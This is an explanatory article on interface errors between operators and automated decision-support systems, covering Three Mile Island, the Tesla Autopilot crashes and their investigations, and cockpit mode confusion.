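# Human-machine interface errors in decision support

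## What is decision support, and what is an interface error?

A decision support system is an automated system that gathers information, interprets it, gives warnings or recommends an action, while a person remains responsible for making the decision or supervising the system. Examples include the collision warning in an airliner's cockpit, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and the route planner in a car. The person, generally called the operator, may be a driver, pilot, clinician, analyst or military commander.

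An interface error is a wrong decision or action caused by a mismatch between the operator's picture of the situation and the machine's, or by a wrong picture that either has of the other. It can happen even when the equipment works and the operator is alert and well trained. "Interface" here covers displays and everything else that passes between person and machine, including what training led the person to expect.

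### The four stages that designers can automate

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, in its chapter *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing something a human used to do. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a designer may automate only some of them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out.

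A route planner performs most of these functions. It receives satellite signals and traffic reports, works out where the car is and how long each road will take, and picks a route, but the driver still steers. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same product. A planner that offers several routes with their times leaves more of the decision to the driver than one that starts giving directions at once. Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new work in coordinating with the machine.

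Driver assistance extends to the last function. Level 2 automation steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. A Tesla on Autopilot was using this kind of automation when it struck a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Level 2 can be classed with systems that only advise because the driver still has to decide, every few seconds, whether to let the car carry on. Much like a doctor deciding whether to accept a suggested dose, the driver relies on what they can see of the situation and what they believe about when the system is reliable. But a suggested dose has no effect until the doctor prescribes it, while the car's steering takes effect unless the driver intervenes, so a driver who has stopped paying attention has in practice accepted the advice.

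This kind of supervision is now common well beyond cars. Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that operators today mostly monitor the automation that controls the physical equipment. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome.

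### Where the pictures can differ

We need to distinguish four things: the world, the machine's model of it, the operator's mental model of it, and the picture that the machine and operator each have of the other. The machine's model may be a stored map, a rule, or a pattern that software has extracted from data, and it need not involve anything like understanding. Sometimes the model is only implied, as when an alarm's fixed threshold builds in the assumption that anything below it is harmless.

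A mental model is the operator's working understanding of the situation and of what the system is doing, can do and will do next. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain in a workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that researchers use the term interchangeably with related ideas such as folk theories. Researchers also elicit mental models with very different methods, including interviews, drawings and prediction tests, and each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Two studies of "users' mental models" may therefore have measured different things.

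A mismatch can arise in four places, and a route planner can supply an everyday example of each.

The machine's model can differ from the world, as when the planner uses a year-old map and sends the driver to a bridge that has since closed. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes an emergency care algorithm that predicts from health data what resources a patient's treatment will need. The staff know that the patient does not speak the language, which is not in the data, and will therefore need more resources.

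The operator's mental model can differ from the world. For example, a driver in fog might think she has already passed her junction and ignore a correct instruction to turn off.

The operator can misunderstand the machine. A driver sees a clear road on the display and concludes that there is no traffic jam, when the phone lost its data connection ten minutes ago. Sanchez and colleagues describe a newer example. Programmers can list files in a file called .gitignore, which keeps them out of the shared record of a project. A user who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. Another error of this kind is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another.

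Finally, the machine's model of the operator can be wrong. For example, a route planner set for a car may direct a lorry driver towards a low bridge. This category also includes wrong assumptions about what the operator wants. Schrills and Franke point out that a machine's procedure encodes priorities, such as how to trade off time, tolls and safety. These need not match the user's priorities exactly, but they should not conflict with them on the main aims.

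*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework with fewer parts, the three gaps between the AI's model, the user's mental model and the real-world context. The system's model of its user should be treated separately, because it can be wrong even when the system is right about the real world. For example, a driving aid can map the road correctly but misjudge the driver.

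A mismatch between the system's picture of the situation and the operator's can be harmless or even useful. If a map is out of date and the driver can see a barrier across the bridge, the disagreement will prompt a driver who knows that maps go out of date to turn round. The outcome is worse when the operator also misunderstands the machine and resolves the disagreement in its favour. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, or to let it replace one's own checking. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley used the broader term "misuse" for overreliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it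 is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Interface errors can occur without artificial intelligence. The best-documented case involves a single light on a control panel. Schrills and Franke argue that AI makes the older problems of automation worse without changing their structure. For example, a neural network that controls the heating makes it harder for a household to follow when the heater will come on, but people lost track of simpler controllers too.

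### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The water cooling the reactor heated up and expanded, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let steam and water out. Within seconds the reactor shut itself down and pressure fell again. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

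The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's light on the control panel showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it was still open. Whenever the valve worked, the signal matched the valve's position, so ordinary experience could not correct the operators' misreading. The light was added as a safety improvement after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had stuck open.

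Because the operators believed the valve was closed, they thought no water was leaving through it. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Meanwhile, the water level kept rising in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam keeps the reactor's water under pressure. With water going in, the level rising and no known leak, the operators concluded that the system was filling up.

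Their training had taught them to prevent this. If the whole system fills with water, a condition called "going solid", pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that instructors taught operators to expect pressure and water level to move in the same direction, and that the training simulator always behaved that way. If a trainee let the pressurizer fill, the simulator stopped. So the operators cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, and later began draining water.

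In fact the reactor was running short of water. Pressure had dropped so far that the remaining water began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level in that tank was therefore high, which gave a false idea of how much water covered the core. The operators closed a backup valve at 6.22 a.m., 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full emergency flow would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

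The operators did have evidence against their understanding of the plant. One emergency procedure listed 200°F in the pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But that pipe had run hot for weeks because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor also reasoned that the valve had opened briefly and that the pipe would take time to cool. Both explanations were plausible, and both assumed that the valve was now shut. Falling pressure together with a rising level was harder to explain, and a manager who arrived before 5 a.m. later said he had never seen the combination. By then more than 100 alarms had sounded, and during the accident the printer that logged them fell over two hours behind. The reasoning that led from the light to the reduced flow was sound enough, but the crew too easily fitted the other evidence around it.

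Another crew had already made much the same mistake, so one crew's carelessness does not explain it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. There too the level rose while pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency flow. Nothing serious followed, because that reactor was at only 9 percent power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at the supplier urged the company to send operators clear instructions 13 months before that accident, but no new instructions resulted.

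### Leveson's account of accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a general theory of accidents on this pattern. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* starts from control theory. Anything that controls a process, whether a person or software, needs a model of that process. The model must include the current state, how the variables should relate to each other, and how the process can change. A thermostat's model needs little more than the current and desired temperatures, while controlling air traffic takes a very large model. The controller uses the model to choose an action, then updates the model from feedback.

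Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the process and the controller goes on acting on it. The resulting failure takes one of four forms:

- the controller gives an unsafe command
- the controller does not give a command that safety requires
- the right command comes too early or too late
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The crew at Three Mile Island did not close the backup valve when they needed to, and they cut short an emergency flow that should have continued. People and software can both act on false information about the state of a system. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave its mooring, believing the doors were closed. The software of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft registered a landing while the craft was still descending and shut down the engines.

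According to Leveson, a model can be flawed from the start because of poor training or faulty software, or it can go wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. The valve light gave operators feedback on the command, but they needed feedback on its result. *Engineering a Safer World* traces such problems to the move away from mechanical controls. Operators who stood beside the machinery could hear it, feel its vibration and sense its heat. Once operators sat at a distance, designers had to decide in advance what the operators would need to know, and were unlikely to provide the information needed for situations they had not foreseen. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, regulators had similarly concentrated on the rupture of very large pipes and paid little attention to small leaks.

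The designer also has a mental model of the system, an idealised one formed before the system is built, and the operator's training is based on it. The operator then learns how the real equipment behaves by using it, which may include finding its limits. When the operator and designer disagree, either may be right. Leveson notes that when operators depart from procedure, people see them as doing their job if their model turns out to be better than the designer's, and tend to blame them if it does not.

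Her theory explains well how working parts can still combine to cause an accident. It is less helpful for deciding how much each cause mattered, because a full account of almost any accident includes somebody whose model was wrong. Schrills and Franke, who also describe person and machine as linked control loops, call their version a conceptual framework and leave its predictions for later experiments to test.

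### Machine faults, human slips and the disputed line

In a plain machine fault, a component does not do what its designers intended, as when the relief valve stuck at Three Mile Island. In a plain human slip, a person does something unintended, such as pressing the button next to the right one. A practical test for an interface error is whether the operator would have acted differently with a correct picture of what the machine was doing and what its display meant. The Three Mile Island crew would have had a reason to check the valve itself if they had known that the light showed only that a command had been sent. The event therefore combined a machine fault with an interface error, and the interface error made it a major accident.

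Some events are hard to classify. In November 1978, a mechanic at Three Mile Island tripped a switch on an electrical panel, thinking he was turning on a light, and shut down the entire plant. This could have been a slip or a misreading of a badly arranged panel. The only remedy was a guard over the switch, which would help in either case.

Software makes it harder to separate interface errors from machine failures. Leveson argues that software rarely fails as a valve does, and instead does what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. No protective device failed before the reactor burst. The operators added heat partly because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. That part fits the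 definition of an interface error. But everyone involved, including the designers, also believed that the chemicals in the reactor could not react with each other. A false belief shared by all parties is a serious cause of accidents, but it is not an interface error because there is no mismatch between them.

The dispute over the human side is sharper because blame and money depend on it. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that operators' behaviour is a product of their environment, and that design error is often very hard to separate from operator error. Operators routinely adapt written procedures to get the work done, so investigators can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. On this view, the common finding that operator error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents partly reflects where investigators stop looking. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three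 Mile Island took a more moderate position. It said that the operators had taken improper actions, and that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. But it denied that these actions were the fundamental causes, which it said included deficient training and confusing procedures.

Verdicts on the same accident can differ widely, as they did after an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had taken the letter R to stand for a radio beacon near Cali, but the flight computer used a different naming convention from the published charts. The official investigators named four causes, all failings of the crew, including not going back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation became confusing. They listed the naming convention only as a contributory factor, along with the computer's removal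 of intermediate points from the display once the crew selected a direct route. In later litigation, a jury held the airline 75 percent responsible, the navigation-data company Jeppesen 17 percent and the equipment maker Honeywell 8 percent. Leveson calls the percentages arbitrary and of no use in preventing future accidents, but welcomes the jury's refusal to accept that the pilots alone had caused the crash.

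## What happened in the 2016 Tesla Autopilot crash?

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck's trailer on a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 automation, was controlling the steering and speed. Neither the car nor the driver braked.

The car stored detailed data, and two US agencies studied the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends improvements, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and decides whether a design has a safety defect.

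### The collision

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide median, and the truck was coming the other way. At 4:36 p.m. the truck turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof. The car travelled about 910 feet further and broke a utility pole. The truck driver was unhurt.

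The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. Investigators found no mechanical fault that would have affected either vehicle's handling or braking. The road comes over a crest about 1,130 feet before the junction. A car travelling at 74 mph covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, so the two drivers had at most that long to see each other. The truck was in the car's path for only part of that time. A motorist behind the truck said that the Tesla had already come over the crest when the truck began to turn. NHTSA estimated from its reconstruction that the Tesla driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. The NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

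The truck driver had a duty to give way, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so. His blood contained the active ingredient of cannabis, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

The Tesla driver's last recorded action was raising the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. After that he did not brake, steer or touch the controls.

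### What the car could detect

The car's forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and its automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated. Nothing in the car's data indicates that it detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object.

The braking system combined a camera with a radar and acted only when the two agreed. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the camera's software recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, which did not include the side of a trailer as a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path. The system could therefore recognise a truck ahead in the same lane, but could not reliably recognise one seen from the side. The cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera had detected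 but could not classify, but only if the radar detected it too.

Other manufacturers' emergency braking had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the Williston crash, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. A research project for NHTSA, which reported in 2011, found that a crossing vehicle is in view so briefly that test systems recognised it very late or not at all. Emergency braking also has to avoid false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is itself a hazard.

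Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, mention speculation that the sensors failed to distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, or that the software mistook it for an overhead sign. Either could be true, but the system's design is enough to explain the outcome. The software behaved as its developers intended in a place where that behaviour was unsafe, which is the kind of software accident Leveson describes.

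### Why Autopilot worked on that road

A system that cannot detect crossing traffic is much safer on a road that has none. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. The NTSB examined how Tesla kept drivers within this domain, and distinguished hard constraints, which the software imposes, from soft constraints, which are only instructions to the driver.

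Autopilot required the driver to wear a seat belt and show signs of engagement, and it would steer only when the car detected lane markings. If the software could not establish the speed limit, it held the car to 45 mph. On a road without a central divider, it allowed no more than 5 mph above the limit.

The owner's manual stated that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, was for "highways and limited-access roads", and warned against using it on city streets. Vehicles join and leave a limited-access road by ramps, so nothing crosses it. US 27A has junctions and private driveways, but the car did not enforce the manual's limits, so the driver could still switch Autopilot on.

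Tesla's software classed US 27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The software appears to have sorted roads mainly by whether they had a central divider, while some passages in the manual sorted them by access. Tesla also told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, which describes the crash site. Tesla had therefore defined the intended roads in more than one way, and the software's definition left out access, the feature that mattered most at Williston. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote in a separate statement that US 27A is arguably a highway. A driver who had read the manual carefully could still have thought he was following it.

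This was a design choice, since the car already identified the type of road it was on from satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers use such information to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for.

### How the car inferred attention

Autopilot depended on the driver watching the road, but the car had no sensor to track where he was looking. Instead, it measured torque, the slight turning force that hands put on a steering wheel, as a substitute for measuring attention.

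If the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for long enough, it displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel". A chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. If the driver still did nothing for another five seconds, the car slowed down in its lane. Touching the wheel at any stage reset the sequence, and the driver could do this as often as he liked.

Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without detectable torque, and sooner if there was no vehicle ahead. At 45 mph or less, it appeared only if the car was on a sharp enough bend. At 74 mph, a car travels more than a mile in one minute and about six miles in five.

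The driver's last trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The longest period without detection was nearly six minutes. The car displayed the message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but it never sounded the second. He seems to have touched the wheel mainly to clear the warning, since the car detected his hands as many times as it displayed the message. He always did so before the second chime, so the software treated him as sufficiently engaged.

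The 25 seconds may understate how long he held the wheel, because hands can rest on a wheel without registering any torque, as the NTSB noted in its later report on a crash at Mountain View, California. It is more dangerous for the system to treat a driver as engaged when he is touching the wheel but not looking at the road. The NTSB therefore called torque a poor surrogate for engagement, and by then some manufacturers were starting to use cameras that tracked the driver's head or eyes.

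Tesla shortened the delays before warnings in September 2016. On preferred roads at more than 45 mph, the first message came after two minutes, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. Drivers who received repeated warnings lost Autosteer for the rest of the drive. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, set a limit of 15 seconds.

### What the driver may have believed

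The driver was a 40-year-old man who had bought the car new in 2015. Banks and colleagues say he had about nine months' experience with the car. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, so he could have used it for about seven months at most. He had also appeared in online videos testing what the system could do.

The driver's conduct on the last trip is consistent with high confidence in Autopilot. He left it in control for minutes at a time, and earlier in the trip he had used it on State Road 24, which has no central divider. The NTSB concluded that he relied on the automation too much and did not understand its limits. In its analysis, the NTSB was more careful, saying that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it. If he did not know the guidance, he clearly had a wrong mental model, but a driver can also know that a system has limits and still look away because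 nothing has gone wrong so far.

The videos do not show whether he trusted Autopilot too much, because a person who experiments with a system may come to trust it too much but may also learn more about its weaknesses than other owners do. His speed is not good evidence of trust either, since he had received eight speeding tickets in about five years, all before Tesla released Autopilot.

Nobody knows why the driver did not react. His phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash, although his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination. Investigators found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs. The camera images recovered from the car came from an earlier event, and no recording shows where he was looking.

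The driver may have been looking elsewhere and missed the truck because the car did not flag it, which would be an omission error. Or he may have seen the truck and wrongly believed that the car could detect it and would brake. The first explanation seems more likely, because a driver watching the trailer get closer would probably have braked at the last moment, even if too late. But the car's data cannot rule out the second.

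### How the agencies and Tesla explained the crash

NHTSA closed its inquiry on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect in Autopilot or the emergency braking. It reasoned that the braking system matched the state of the industry and that Autopilot required a driver's full attention at all times. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

NHTSA considered whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention. It described distractions of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable", and noted that manufacturers must design with inattentive drivers in mind. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might be distracted, fall asleep or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and NHTSA found that their safeguards dealt with any unreasonable risk. It also reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, a figure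 that covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on.

Tesla's position rested on its warnings and the driver's duty. Drivers had to accept an agreement before using Autosteer for the first time, and each time they switched it on, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. These warnings were frequent and clear, but they did not mention that the car might fail to brake for a truck crossing the road. NHTSA observed that BMW's manual did state that its cruise control would not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations in which its features might fail, then warned generally that they might fail for many other reasons.

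In September 2017, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by allowing drivers to disengage for long periods and to use the system on roads that the manufacturer had advised against. The NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely needs them. Hart and the board's chairman also criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know that they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but the public may conclude from the name that they need not pay attention.

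NHTSA and the NTSB agreed on almost all the facts. Their conclusions differed partly because NHTSA was looking for a defect that would justify legal action, while the NTSB was looking for causes and remedies. But they also disagreed about whether Tesla's safeguards were good enough. The NTSB had the better evidence on this point, because the driver had met the monitoring system's requirements throughout a trip on which it hardly ever detected his hands on the wheel.

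Banks and colleagues, who study human factors at the University of Southampton, put more weight on the design. They use the psychologist Ulric Neisser's model, in which a person's expectations direct what they look at and do, and the resulting experience changes those expectations. On most drives, no truck crosses the road at the wrong moment, so the driver would have learned from months of reliable performance that the car could cope. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time can therefore produce a worse mental model than one that often needs help. The valve light at Three Mile Island was similar, since it normally matched the valve's actual position.

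According to the paper, an attentive driver would have seen the truck pulling out, checked whether the display showed it and whether the car was slowing, noticed the conflict and taken control. Banks and colleagues conclude that the driver had an inappropriate mental model, and that the underlying cause was closer to "designer error" than to driver error. The phrase comes from Alphonse Chapanis, who applied it to Second World War bombers whose pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps.

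Their argument explains well why a sensible person might stop monitoring, but it explains this particular driver's behaviour less well. The authors acknowledge that their analysis is subjective, relies on the official reports and cannot be validated. They also overstate their disagreement with NHTSA, which they say named "human error" as the primary cause. NHTSA's closing document discusses distraction and driver behaviour but contains no such finding. The case against the design is the same whether the driver misunderstood Autopilot or became bored, because the car allowed him to stop watching for minutes at a time on a road with cross traffic.

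### Mountain View and Delray Beach

A crash at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 involved the same weakness in driver monitoring but a different technical failure. A Tesla Model X was following another car in a carpool lane on US Highway 101, with Autopilot on and the cruising speed set to 75 mph. An exit lane split off to the left ahead, leaving a widening triangle of unmarked pavement between the two lanes.

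The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. Autosteer turned the car left, towards the triangle, 5.9 seconds before impact, without any alert. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the triangle and no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph, as it would in a clear lane. The 38-year-old driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and he died in hospital. The crash cushion in front of the barrier had been damaged in another collision 11 days earlier, and the NTSB thought he would most likely have survived if it had been repaired.

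Autopilot created the danger in this crash, whereas at Williston it failed to respond to somebody else's mistake. The driver had less than six seconds to react after the car's first wrong movement, so even a brief distraction could have been fatal. The NTSB found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It again blamed overreliance and ineffective monitoring, but its probable cause began with Autopilot steering the car out of its lane.

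On 1 March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot active struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. It was the state's second such collision in less than three years. The NTSB considered it alongside the Williston and Mountain View crashes and a 2018 collision with a fire truck in Culver City, California, and concluded that drivers were still using Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for.

By the time of the Mountain View crash, Tesla had made its instructions more precise. The text that drivers had to accept now said that Autosteer was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and "no cross-traffic". But this was still only a soft constraint, because drivers could activate Autopilot on any road where the car could detect lane markings. The NTSB classed Tesla's response to its 2017 recommendations as unacceptable. It also criticised NHTSA for waiting for problems to occur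 and for failing to investigate thoroughly how drivers misused Autopilot.

### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA later came to agree with much of the NTSB's view. It reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

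NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to the driver in 109 of these frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, more than ten seconds in 19, and less than two seconds in only eight. NHTSA also examined drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. A fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembled the Williston crash. A Tesla travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer.

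The most important finding was that these drivers met Tesla's own criteria for engagement when they crashed. In another group of crashes, the driver had apparently moved the wheel and cancelled Autosteer by accident, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on using the system. Unlike the other systems NHTSA tested, Autopilot resisted the driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

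These figures show that inattention like the Williston driver's was not an isolated case. They do not show whether cars crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because NHTSA started from reported crashes, had no reliable count of unreported ones, and warned that Tesla did not learn of every crash.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, covering about two million vehicles. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and offered changes meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which is close to the definition of an interface error. In 2017, by contrast, the agency had concluded that Tesla had dealt with the risk of misuse. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to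 check whether the recall had worked. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported that a separate inquiry, into crashes of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system in poor visibility, was still under way in July 2026.

### The Benavides verdict

A jury considered what a driver believed about Autopilot in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither of them was in the car or had chosen to rely on Autopilot.

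On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned the company 33 percent of the fault, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). It thus attributed the crash to both the driver's conduct and the product's design, much as the NTSB had done for Williston. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the trial evidence more than supported it.

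Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Much of the outside support for the company focuses on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that these damages have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the whole judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

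The dispute over liability still centers on what the driver, McGee, believed about Autopilot. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that he was misled about its safety, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Tesla says his recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. On 9 November 2026, it was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

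## How do operators misread what a system is doing?

A Tesla driver who accidentally cancels Autosteer but still believes the car is steering is experiencing mode confusion. Airline pilots had the same problem decades earlier, when computers took over much of the flying, and most of the detailed research is on cockpits.

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) uses "automation surprise" for any case in which an automated system behaves in a way its operator does not expect. Mode confusion is a common cause, but an operator who knows the mode can still be surprised. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, distinguishes between misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what it will do next.

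### Sarter and Woods's cockpit studies

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can follow a planned flight path automatically. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit, or use a separate panel to set single targets such as an altitude or a heading. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude.

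They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for examples of times the system had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so. The answers are therefore better evidence of what kinds of trouble occur than of how often they occur. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and 38 concerned the way the computer planned climbs and descents.

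In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the altitude in the keyboard unit, and the aircraft did not start down when it reached the displayed descent point. Its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots by the time the pilots worked out why. When they did start the descent, the computer used an excessive rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

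Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, and then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, faced situations known to cause difficulty, and answered questions during quiet stretches.

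Most pilots managed the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but they did much worse in unusual situations. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, still controls the thrust levers. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, including at least ten of the experienced ones. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

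The researchers also asked the pilots how to break off an automatic approach if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid a collision. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the approach mode, and seven knew none. Later the researchers switched off the simulated glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from a display that the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

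The simulator had no motion or outside view, and in some emergencies pilots described what they would do instead of doing it. The study also did not compare cockpit designs. It is good evidence that experienced pilots had gaps in their mental models, but weaker evidence of how much the cockpit design contributed to them.

### How the design contributes

Early automation changed mode only when the operator told it to. Newer systems also change mode when they reach a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a 737-300 pilot asks for too steep a climb, for example, the system abandons the requested rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. This is sensible, but the rate of climb can change sharply without either pilot touching anything.

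Sarter and Woods use the same idea to explain the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India, in 1990. The aircraft had entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. Pilots could select this mode, but the aircraft also entered it if they chose a lower altitude while it was levelling off within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was that close, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

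Operators also find it harder to keep track of a control whose effect depends on the current mode. Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents* describes a study of throttle levers, control columns and switches that work this way. In some of the accidents examined, such a control started the sequence of events or kept the crew from intervening in time.

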